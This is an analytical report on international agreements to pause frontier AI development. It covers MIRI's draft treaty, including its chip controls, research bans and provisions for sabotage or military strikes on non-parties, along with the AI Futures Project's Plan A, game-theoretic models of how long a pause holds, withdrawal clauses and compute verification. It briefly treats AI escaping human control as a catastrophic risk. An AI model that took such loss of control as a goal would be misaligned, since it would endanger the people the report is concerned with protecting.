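For now these five countries mostly provide land and power for models developed by others, and none has a frontier developer. Their dependence on imported chips would make them fairly easy to manage if both powers had signed. The United States and its allies supply most of the advanced chips, and China makes most of the rest. If both refused to supply a host country, it could keep running the chips it had but would struggle to add more.

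The same countries have more freedom while the two powers are rivals. A government that Washington turned down could turn to Huawei instead. In Anthropic's pessimistic scenario for 2028, Huawei and Alibaba data centers are spread across cheaper markets. Each power would also be tempted to excuse violations by a country it wanted as a partner, as the United States did in 2008 when it pushed to exempt India from the nuclear trade rules.

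## A draft treaty to halt superintelligence and its rules for non-parties

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, they would still have to decide what to do about countries that refused. The most detailed published plan for this comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence (AI much better than people at every kind of thinking). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles, with a commentary on each.

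MIRI expects superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone, and wants to postpone its development, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely. MIRI adds that even a 10 percent chance of extinction should be enough to persuade a government. The draft is much harsher toward outsiders than earlier treaties because, if MIRI is right, everyone would die if even one outsider built superintelligence. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, stayed in force after North Korea built a bomb.

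### What members would give up

The United States and China would lead the coalition and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. A technical body under the council would track chips, monitor training and propose changes to the limits.

The draft bans any new training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs need no permission. Existing models may get at most 10^23 operations of further training, a rule aimed at upgrades like the one that turned Kimi K3 into K3.1 Pro.

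These limits are low. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 operations to train its V3 model in 2024, and OpenAI used more than 10^25 for GPT-4, released in 2023. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on that scale. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. The American rule of November 2026 on renting chips to Chinese companies starts at about 760 H100s.

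Scher and colleagues estimate how quickly clusters of different sizes would reach the limits if their owners used them efficiently:

| Number of H100 chips | Time to 10^22 operations | Time to 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours |

Inspectors would have to monitor large data centers continuously because their owners could break the ban in an afternoon, whereas someone hiding 16 chips could do little harm quickly.

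Limits on computing alone would become less effective over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take about 10^22 in a little over four years, and nobody would have to report training it. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, let people train it across many small sites, or improve AI chips. Research on uses such as drug discovery or self-driving cars would stay legal if it did not advance general abilities.

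### Chips for members only

Under Article I, only members may own or operate AI chips in quantities that could lead to superintelligence without supervision. Members must also "assist, or not impede" reasonable efforts to stop outsiders. As MIRI's *Summary* (2026) points out, members aren't themselves required to enforce the ban on non-signatories, so a small country could join without having to take part in sanctions or attacks.

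Article VI makes access to AI chips a reason to join. The technical body would normally approve chip sales to members and refuse sales to anyone else. Sales of chipmaking machines would need the consent of both the United States and China, even when the buyer was a member, because a country might join, build factories and then leave. These rules offer an inducement to a country that wants AI for its hospitals and businesses, but they use denial of hardware to coerce one that wants to develop its own frontier models.

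The threat is stronger than most trade threats because so few companies make the equipment. ASML of the Netherlands is the only supplier of the most advanced chipmaking machines, and Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. China is building its own supply chain, which is one reason the plan needs China as a member. China would object to Taiwan signing as a state, so Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which Taiwan lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear sites.

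In a later post on non-party states, MIRI adds technical help and cost-sharing for poorer members, use of the coalition's computers for beneficial projects, and a ban on importing AI services from outsiders. But the draft lets non-parties rent monitored chips inside member countries, which would give them much of what membership offers without inspections at home. MIRI says members could also ban these rentals, which would make joining more attractive but give outsiders more reason to build their own chips.

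### Watching outsiders and settling disputes

Article X encourages but does not require members to look for dangerous projects in non-party countries. It also promises asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Under Article VIII, a member may not allow people in its jurisdiction to fund, teach, host or otherwise help banned research, even if the research takes place abroad. MIRI wants researchers to risk arrest if they move abroad to evade the ban, and it wants the coalition to pay former AI developers to work on safer subjects. Governments did something similar in the 1990s, when they paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research.

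Socialization plays a smaller part in the draft. The hope is that making the banned work disreputable would stop much of it, since most researchers are expected to want to be law-abiding and employed. All members would also meet every three years to review the treaty, but non-parties would have no seat at these meetings and no say in the rules before they join.

When one member suspects another of a violation, Article XI gives the accused government 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council orders an inspection, the country must let inspectors in within 24 hours. If the council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, make the country give up chips, or call for sanctions.

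This procedure would work well against most members but badly against the United States and China, the two that matter most. Because the council acts by consensus, either country could block an inspection of its own data centers or a finding against itself. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version published alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would have let a council of 15 countries order inspections by majority vote. The veto in the later version probably makes it easier for the two powers to sign, but it leaves the coalition without a neutral overseer. Each power would have to rely on its own intelligence agencies to monitor the other, as the draft commits both to do.

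### Protective actions

Article XII authorizes what it calls protective actions, in which a member may sabotage a project by hacking it, seize its chips or destroy them by military force. Except in an emergency, members should first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

A single member may act against another member or a non-party on "credible evidence" of a project, without asking the council first. It must limit harm to civilians, publicly explain what it is attacking and what would end the attack, and stop once the danger is over. It may not use the action to take territory or change a government. Other members promise not to retaliate. The council reviews each action afterward, but again by consensus, so it could not condemn an American or Chinese attack unless the attacker agreed.

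Force is one of Stedman's two remedies for total spoilers, but the draft doesn't distinguish between types of spoiler. Article II presumes that anyone who trains a model above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. That would include a country that trained its own equivalent of DeepSeek V3 for use in schools, though it would be a limited spoiler at most. The presumption has a practical purpose, because nobody could prove a developer's intentions before the end of a training run that lasts a few hours. The requirement that force be necessary and proportionate should protect the school project from bombing, but the attacking government would be the first to judge whether its attack met that requirement.

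### Weak points the authors concede

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If China joined but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, they thought the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The plan therefore depends on stopping countries outside the treaty as well as outlasting them.

MIRI concedes that research in non-party states could gradually cancel the coalition's advantage in chips, but expects a country with little compute to need many years to do this. That seems reasonable for a country working alone, but less so if talented researchers move there or if members secretly send projects abroad. MIRI lists both as dangers.

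Members might also leave because they doubt that the coalition can stop an outsider. If a non-party starts a project and one member fears that sanctions and sabotage will fail, that member may decide to race, since it still has its own chips. Other members then have two racers to worry about. The outsider can trigger this without being close to success, much as the extremists in Kydd and Walter's model can end a peace process without defeating anyone. MIRI acknowledges that its draft makes the problem worse by letting members keep their chips. Destroying all AI chips and the factories that make them might give the world a decade's warning of a new project, but people would lose the benefits of existing AI.

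Commercial pressure could keep the coalition small from the start. Companies in non-party countries would have lower costs and could undercut companies in member countries, so companies would lobby their governments not to join. Monitoring costs would burden small countries most. MIRI hopes that the United States, China and other large economies would pay most of these costs in the early years.

Verifying compliance with the research ban may be the weakest part of the plan. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given before the draft came out, Scher (2025) called it "one of our big question marks" and said small data centers would also be hard to find. Inspectors could interview researchers, track where they work and be stationed inside companies, because the leading AI companies employ only a few thousand technical staff. Scher warned that these methods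 would help much less once AI systems did most of the research.

That warning has become more pressing. The draft allows existing models to keep running because, in August 2025, they did not seem capable of advancing AI much by themselves. By June 2026, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code. A treaty signed now would probably have to control what people use existing models for, which Scher and colleagues expect to be much harder than spotting a large training run.

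The plan also needs the United States and China to want it. A proposal that eva b described on the forum LessWrong would start with middle powers instead. These countries would restrict exports of AI hardware and software, and imports of AI services from non-members, to press other countries, including the superpowers, into accepting rules like MIRI's. The dominance of the Netherlands and Taiwan in chipmaking makes this more plausible, although both depend on the United States for their defense.

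### Could enforcement start a war?

MIRI's draft treaty would allow members to bomb a country for training an AI model, though nobody bombed India, Pakistan or Israel for building nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The country may see such a strike as an attack on its economy over a danger it doesn't believe in. If it had never signed the treaty, the members' promise not to retaliate would not bind it. The draft cites the right of self-defense in the UN Charter, but a training run is not an armed attack, and the Charter describes that right as applying "if an armed attack occurs".

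A strike on a nuclear-armed country could lead to nuclear war. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, wrote in Time magazine in 2023 that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

Scher and colleagues reply that governments that understood the threat would use force even without a treaty. They hope written rules will ensure that other measures come first, limit any attack and make the consequences clear to a reckless government. Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, describes the coalition as a defensive alliance of former rivals against an urgent shared threat. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue that some governments may be reckless enough to go ahead whatever others believe, so monitoring and strict enforcement are necessary.

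These replies are strongest when everyone agrees about the danger. A government that expected superintelligence to kill its own people would have little reason to build it and would rarely need to be threatened. The threat matters for governments that disagree, and those governments are also the most likely to see it as aggression and retaliate.

Force is also more credible against weak countries than strong ones. MIRI offers Iran and North Korea as examples of how the world treats countries that pursue dangerous technology. Iran had no nuclear weapons when a computer attack destroyed uranium centrifuges there in 2010, or when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. North Korea has nuclear weapons and has faced sanctions but no attack. A coalition could probably shut down a project in a small country that depended on smuggled chips, but neither the United States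 nor China could safely do the same to the other.

Between those two, Scher and colleagues mention a less violent option that they left out of the draft. Each government could install switches in the other's data centers that would permanently disable the chips. Using one would still be a hostile act, but it would kill nobody. Each government would have to trust the other not to use the switches in a trade dispute.

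### Banning research

In the United States, a ban on publishing AI research might violate the constitutional right to free speech. Since 1946, American law has treated some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone thinks of it. The government invoked this rule in 1979 to stop a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the rule was constitutional. In his talk, Scher also discussed a lawsuit over limits on publishing encryption code, which likewise ended without a binding answer. He concluded, reasonably, that the law is ambiguous. A central part of the treaty could therefore fail in an American court after China had already accepted it.

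Political objections may matter as much. The head of the technical body could immediately widen the definition of restricted research for up to 30 days without a vote. Governments would also track researchers' jobs, and an agency with those powers could use them against people who had nothing to do with superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research and want the ban to be as narrow as possible, but they argue that the present course threatens freedom more because it could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is close will find that comparison much less persuasive.

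### How such a treaty could fail in China

The campaign group ControlAI has published another treaty plan, *A Narrow Path*, which relies on national regulators independent of politicians. A critic who looked for ways the plan could fail concluded that it would face problems in China, where regulators answer to the Communist Party and powerful companies have connections in government.

Local officials could be a bigger problem than national ones, since their careers depend on growth and prestige. When Beijing tried to reduce smog between 2013 and 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled air monitors, until the central government sent its own inspectors. Much of the illegal CFC-11 came from the same two provinces. A city proud of its AI company might protect it in the same way. The company could also train several models, each under the limit, and merge them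 into a stronger one. China's leaders would also lose less by leaving the treaty as the country makes more of its own chips.

MIRI's draft avoids some of these problems. It puts foreign inspectors in the data centers, allows only approved methods in monitored runs, and requires supervision of chip factories. It still relies on local authorities to find small clusters and on a national agency to punish researchers. China's civilian nuclear industry may offer a workable model, because Party-controlled regulators there work alongside international inspectors. The critic also thought the United States might currently be a bigger obstacle to an agreement than China.

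### Leaving the treaty

MIRI's draft treaty has no end date. A member may leave after 12 months' notice, during which it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines under supervision. If it later starts a dangerous project, the others may still attack it. A government leaving to race toward superintelligence would be unlikely to cooperate with these steps. Scher and colleagues also admit that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

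Finke examines how such an agreement might end. He assumes that China and the NATO countries have signed a limit on training while some weaker countries remain outside. None of the earlier treaties he surveys ends when its members achieve a defined goal. They mostly set rules for leaving early.

| Treaty | Notice a member must give | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Two years, to end no earlier than 1936 | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
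| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Three months | North Korea left, though many members reject its withdrawal |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Three months | Nobody has left |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | One year, after four years as a member | Nobody has left |
| START, 1991 | Six months | Later agreements replaced it |
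| New START, 2010 | Three months | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty has expired |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | One year, after an initial three years | The United States left, rejoined and gave notice again |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | One year, and no leaving during a war | Nobody has left, but no nuclear-armed state joined |

Long notice periods did not keep Japan or the United States in, and a short one has not emptied the Biological Weapons Convention.

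Finke recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawing from an AI agreement. He thinks members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead if a non-party that used to be far behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data center for them. Developers expect the fastest gigawatt-scale data center now planned to take 12 months to build, but the fastest completed frontier data center took only about four. A member that detected the construction on the first day and gave notice immediately would be free to train by the time the data center was ready.

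The calculation assumes that members can neither prevent nor predict an outsider's growth in compute. If they could, Finke says, the notice period might be different, and if no outsider could realistically catch up, he would leave out the withdrawal clause. The calculation also assumes a limit near the output of a whole frontier data center. MIRI's limit is much lower. An outsider could put 1,000 chips in an existing building and reach that limit in 12 days, so four months would be too slow.

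Under MIRI's 12-month notice period, a member would still be bound eight months after the outsider's data center was ready, and it would have given up its chips by then. That is tolerable only if the coalition can stop the outsider. A four-month notice period would let members leave before they are overtaken, in case the coalition cannot stop the outsider. But a member that simply wants to race could also leave, and the others would have only four months to change its mind or prepare.

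Omitting a withdrawal clause might not keep members in the treaty either. International treaty law sometimes lets a state withdraw because of a fundamental change that nobody foresaw. Finke thinks this would likely apply if a non-party gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. He expects great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations if they cannot shut off one another's chips.

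### Deciding when the danger has passed

MIRI suggests that members could lift the limits once safety researchers have a years-long record of success, experts agree that their methods work, governments can control misuse, and a single internationally monitored project is ready to take over development.

Finke looks for tests for when to lift the limits that are accurate, easy to verify and acceptable to governments that want to keep control of their own policy. A period without AI accidents would be easy to observe, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident, and safety under the limits is weak evidence of safety without them. A panel of experts could judge the danger more accurately, but governments might weigh the risks differently and refuse to be bound by the panel's judgment. A fixed end date is clear, but companies that expected the limits to expire would spend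 the time preparing to race.

He recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. If the members could not agree, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A government that wanted to end the limits could therefore reject every proposal and wait for the agreement to expire. MIRI's draft, by contrast, favors whichever power prefers the freeze, because either the United States or China could veto any relaxation.

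## Plan A: how long a verified two-power pause could hold

Scher and colleagues would freeze AI training at low limits until the danger has passed, possibly for decades. The AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, doubts that an agreement would last that long. It released its own plan, *AI 2040*, on July 9, 2026 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). In this scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls it Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. After interviewing Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) reported that the group gives something like Plan A a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, and expects about a 15 percent risk of catastrophe even if it does.

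### What each side declares and what inspectors check

In the scenario, the two governments reach an agreement in 2029. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that China accepts partly because it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. Both countries declare their compute and stop training new models while they set up inspections. Training resumes in the early 2030s under a common ceiling on capability, which the two governments raise together. In 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, they stop raising it. They spend five years using those models to work out how to make stronger ones safe, and restart in 2040.

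The inspectors would mainly track chips. Because so few factories make advanced AI chips, inspectors stationed there could follow every new chip to a licensed data center. They would trace older chips through sales records, and the plan estimates they would find 98.5 percent. Those chips would move to data centers that the other country can audit, and training could happen only there. Companies would have to publish their algorithms and let outsiders examine their models. But the plan advises against publishing the weights of frontier models, because a secret project could build on them, as *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* explains.

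The project estimates that a country hiding the remaining 1.5 percent of its chips would need more than a decade to build AI that could rapidly improve itself and give the country a decisive advantage. That is one reason to finish by 2040. Another is that arms agreements tend to break down, as the START treaties did after about thirty years.

The two countries would keep building data centers during the pause, so if the agreement collapsed they could race with far more compute than they had at the start. The researcher Tom Davidson calls this adding "dry tinder", according to *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*. Under Plan A, each country would build its new data centers where its rival could easily seize them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the agreement ended, each would destroy its own machines to keep the other from taking them. Congress seems unlikely to agree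 to put America's most valuable computers in Mongolia.

### Why a paused leader stays ahead for longer than its lead

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long a pause like this could last if each country kept to it only while that served its interests. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a leader and a follower that pause for 36 months. The follower can make progress in two ways. It does its own research, and it learns from whatever the leader has already achieved, which Gan calls diffusion. The further behind it is, the more there is to learn:

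follower's speed = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

In symbols, this is dF_B/dt = a + δ(F − F_B) while the follower is behind. F is the leader's capability, F_B is the follower's, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. In Gan's full model, the follower's own research also speeds up as compute grows and as AI gets better at helping with research.

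Call the gap G, and its size when the leader stops G₀. Since only the follower is now moving, the gap shrinks at the follower's speed:

dG/dt = −(a + δG)

Solving this gives the gap after t months:

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower catches up when this reaches zero, which takes

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG₀/a)

For example, suppose the follower advances by 1 unit a month and is 6 units behind, so its raw lag is six months. Its own research contributes 0.2 of that monthly unit and diffusion contributes 0.8, which makes δ 0.8/6, or 0.133. The formula gives ln(5)/0.133, or about 12 months.

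| Months since the leader stopped | Gap (units) | Follower's speed (units a month) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 0.20 |

The follower slows down because it is running out of things to learn from the leader. If it had made all its progress through its own research, it would have caught up in six months.

The 12-month figure is one of Gan's starting assumptions. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimated that the United States is 4 to 8 months ahead and that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. Gan chose the model's parameters to match both estimates. In the model, both can be right only if diffusion supplies about 81 percent of the follower's progress, a share nobody has measured directly. The open-weight developers discussed earlier would catch up sooner if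 they kept their old pace until then, as the simple estimates there assumed.

A leader that slows down instead of stopping stays ahead for good if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, which in Gan's calibration is about 13 percent of the leader's full speed. The leader could do that with less than 1 percent of its compute. Its lead would still shrink, leaving it less time to react if it later had to stop.

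### How the response window shrinks

When both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same. But their data centers keep growing, and Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating in the second year therefore catches up faster than one that starts on the first day, which shortens the response window, the time the leader has to notice and respond.

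Whether the follower cheats depends on what it stands to gain. Gan gives both countries the same invented payoffs. Each country values survival at 1 and complete control over advanced AI at 4, and expects half of that control if neither gets decisively ahead. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if only one develops AI and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2.

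- If both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.
- If both race, each gets 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0.
- A country that cheats and gets away with it receives 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.
- The country that keeps waiting meanwhile gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

Without monitoring, both countries would cheat, because cheating is worth more whether the other country pauses (3.2 against 2.5) or cheats (1.0 against 0.6). With monitoring, a cheat may be caught in time, in which case the other country restarts and both end up with 1.0. If p is the chance of catching the cheat in time, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p on average. That falls to 2.5, the value of keeping to the pause, when p is about 32 percent, so inspectors can deter cheating even if they would fail to catch most of it in time.

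Inspectors have to work faster to keep p at 32 percent as the window shrinks. Gan measures monitoring by the average number of times a month that inspectors would discover a secret program. If that rate is m and the window is w months, the chance of discovery in time is 1 − e^(−mw), so deterrence requires m to be at least 0.383/w. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m. Since a pause is worth only 1.5 more than a race, neither country will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. The rate needed for deterrence reaches that maximum when w is 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. With a shorter window, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would lower each country's payoff by more than the 1.5 it gains from a pause.

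| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Discoveries a month that deter cheating | Value of pausing after monitoring costs (a race is worth 1.00) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. Neither government has new aims by then, and only the opportunity has changed. Greenhill and Major also explained spoilers in civil wars by changes in opportunity.

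Real governments would probably demand much more than a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat. At the lowest rate that deters cheating at the start, inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a secret program. If each government insisted on a 50 percent chance of catching the other in time, monitoring would cost 1.56 on the first day under Gan's formulas, slightly more than the 1.5 that a pause is worth. In this example, the agreement is worthwhile only if both governments trust mainly in incentives to prevent cheating.

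### What moves the date

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement is worth keeping |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worth starting |
| A country needs two months to restart after a discovery | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
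| The follower has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it | Never worth starting |

With monitoring at half the cost, the agreement doesn't break down at month 31.8, because too little of the 36-month pause is left for a secret program to catch up. Equal safety research helps because it makes the pause safer without making cheating more rewarding. In this example, it lowers the chance of catastrophe during a pause from 10 to 6.8 percent, so both countries have more to lose by ending it.

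Gan also tried risks closer to those in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race leads to catastrophe 80 percent of the time and a completed 36-month pause only 2.3 percent. With these risks, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. At first, a race is so dangerous that a government that caught its rival cheating would do better to stay paused, and the rival knows this. The threat to restart in response to cheating becomes believable only after about six months of safety research. If an unrestricted race led to catastrophe only 28 percent of the time, the agreement would fail almost at once because the countries would gain so little from pausing.

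These dates are only illustrative, because Gan invented the payoffs and monitoring costs and modeled only two players. The model also treats being overtaken as a decisive defeat, although in the calibration a leader that waited out the whole pause would still reach the most advanced AI first. It counts the resources that monitoring uses but leaves out the risk of letting a rival's inspectors into data centers, which may worry a government more. The general result, that the same visible lead gives less and less time if compute keeps growing, is more robust than the dates.

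### Plan A's five years

Plan A's final pause lasts 60 months, well beyond the period Gan models. Extending the same equations gives rough estimates. By month 48, the follower could catch up in about two months, and near the end of the fifth year, in a little over one. Monitoring would then have to cost about a sixth of what Gan assumes, and inspectors would have to discover a secret program within about three months on average. A government that needed two months to restart would have no time to respond from about the fourth year on, however cheap the monitoring was.

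One way Plan A could avoid this is to stop building data centers, since the window shrinks only because compute grows. *Suggestions For Further Work* mentions a version of the plan that would limit progress mainly by limiting compute. But the countries would then lose some of the economic benefits that are supposed to make Plan A popular, and would have less compute for safety research.

The other is to limit a cheat to a few chips. The follower in Gan's model secretly restarts its whole national program, which would be very hard in data centers full of the other side's inspectors. If it had only the hidden 1.5 percent of its chips, its own research would run at about 12 percent of normal speed, and in the simplified example above it would take about 26 months to catch up instead of 12. The hidden stock also couldn't grow much while inspectors watched the chip factories, so the window would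 stay open. The 26 months may be an underestimate, because the equation assumes the follower can learn from the leader at full speed without any extra compute. But all of this depends on inspectors finding 98.5 percent of the chips.

### A third developer outside the pause

Neither Plan A nor Gan's model includes a capable developer that refuses to take part. In Plan A, the remaining countries join as observers, following the rules in return for access to AI, data centers on their territory and a share of the wealth. Plan A doesn't treat their participation as essential, on the view that no other country could do much with AI on its own. What follows is inferred from Gan's model, and Gan doesn't report any of it as a result.

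A joint pause by two leaders affects an outsider in the same way as a pause by one. If the outsider resembled Gan's follower, six months behind and equally dependent on the leaders' ideas, it would catch up after 12 months, almost seven months before the agreement between the two powers would break down for internal reasons. An outsider four months behind, roughly the measured lag of the best open-weight models, would catch up in about eight months.

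An outsider could damage the agreement before catching up, because the pause is worth less to both powers if someone else is approaching the frontier. Raising the chance of catastrophe during a pause from 10 to 15 percent, while keeping Gan's other numbers the same, moves the date from month 18.9 to about month 8. Raising only that number is reasonable if the outsider is dangerous mainly because the leaders have stopped. An outsider that would be just as dangerous during a race wouldn't bring the date forward.

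The two powers would also find it harder to read each other's behavior. If the United States restarted training to stay ahead of a developer in a third country, it would look the same to Chinese inspectors as cheating. The extremists Kydd and Walter describe exploited the same kind of doubt. A two-power agreement therefore needs a rule for restarting together, with a test for when an outsider has come close enough to justify it.

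Plan A requires companies to publish their algorithms, which helps the two powers check on each other but also helps the outsider catch up, since it can read the same papers. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, so faster diffusion should shorten it. The plan relies on control of the chip supply to compensate. That could work well against a country that has to import chips, but not against one that already has large data centers or can make its own chips.

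An outsider also undermines Gan's estimates of how much safer a pause makes the world. Gan estimates that with a 24-month pause, the chance of catastrophe is 7 percent if the first country to reach the most advanced AI can end the danger from the other's program. It is 79 percent if the second country carries on to the same level with weaker safety research. A developer that never joined the agreement seems more likely to carry on.

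### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

In Gan's model, governments need monitoring because each would rather cheat than cooperate. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that this preference can change. In their game, two states each decide whether to race toward superintelligence or pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win but carries a 15 percent risk of losing control, which would hurt both states equally. If both pause, one of them eventually wins safely.

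A safe win is worth 1, and C is how bad losing control would be by comparison. A state whose rival is pausing does best to pause too if

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1

W is how much the winner gains over the loser, from 0 to 1. The safety of racing, s, is 0.85. B is how much racing improves the odds of winning, and q is the rival's chance of winning if both pause.

Take two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, so that W is 1 and q is 0.5. If the states are fairly sure how much capability superintelligence requires, B is 1.5. The condition then becomes C ≥ 1.59. If both pause, each has a payoff of 0.5. A state that races alone raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent, but accepts the 15 percent risk if it wins. The table gives a state's own payoff for three values of C, calculated from the paper's formulas:

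| How bad losing control is (C) | Pause while the rival pauses | Race while the rival pauses | Pause while the rival races | Race while the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.06 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

At C = 1 this is the prisoner's dilemma, and both states race. At C = 2 each state prefers to pause if the other does but still races if the other races, so a pause depends on trust. Once C reaches 8.86, each does better by pausing, whatever the other does. The employees' letter of July 2026 described a situation like the one in the middle row.

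Unequal states are harder to bring to a joint pause. If the leader would win 88 percent of the time when both states made the same choice, then at C = 2 it would pause even if the follower raced. The follower would race, because that raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". The follower resembles Stedman's greedy spoiler, and it would stop racing only if it came to see losing control as considerably worse than it does now.

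A threshold of 1.59 looks very low if losing control could mean human extinction, but a state's choice depends as much on the 15 percent risk as on C. The model uses one number for both the risk of racing and the speed a state gains from it, so it can't represent a government that thinks racing is both fast and nearly safe. If racing gave the same advantage with only a 1 percent risk, the threshold for equal states would rise to about 38. Officials who doubt that AI could escape control may therefore keep racing even though they agree that an escape would be terrible.

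Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see the danger. They cite polls showing public concern, the safety institutes that several governments have set up since 2023, and the 2023 call for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures. This is good evidence that people worry more, but weaker evidence that governments have moved closer to a pause, because C is measured against the value of winning, and officials may also have come to value winning more. The paper also leaves out cheating, since it treats a pause as something a state simply chooses. Roussel and colleagues expect more players to leave less room for a moratorium, which agrees with the effect of a third developer on Gan's result.

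Greater danger has opposite effects in the two models. In Roussel and colleagues' model, it makes each state more willing to pause. In Gan's game, it can also make a government unwilling to restart development after catching the other cheating, so its threat to restart no longer deters cheating. Both effects could be real. Fear of losing control may lead governments to sign, but each still has to believe that the other would respond to a breach.

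### Quick detection and the state of verification

Supporters of hardware-based guarantees (checks built into AI chips or attached to them) argued in 2025 that quick detection makes a pause more stable because it reduces what a country can gain by defecting first. If a rival can detect the violation within weeks and restart its own development, the defector gets only a few weeks' head start. Each country then also has less reason to defect out of fear that the other is about to.

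Both models support this. If inspectors in Gan's example took one month on average to discover a secret program, they could deter cheating until the response window fell to about 12 days. In Roussel and colleagues' game, halving the advantage from racing lowers the threshold for equal states from 1.59 to 0.76. The 0.76 figure comes from an extension of their model, which does not include detection. A government must still respond after detecting cheating, and if it argues over the evidence for two months, it has two months less to respond.

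The technology for verifying a pause is not ready. Inspectors can already count chips and visit large data centers, and some chips have security features that could help confirm where they are or what they are running. It is harder to prove to a rival that a data center is only serving customers, and not training a new model, without revealing trade secrets or users' data. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes equipment that countries could add to existing data centers. A country would declare what its chips were doing, and the other side would check samples of the work. By August 2026, researchers had mostly agreed on what a first version should do but were still finishing the design, according to nacicankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*.

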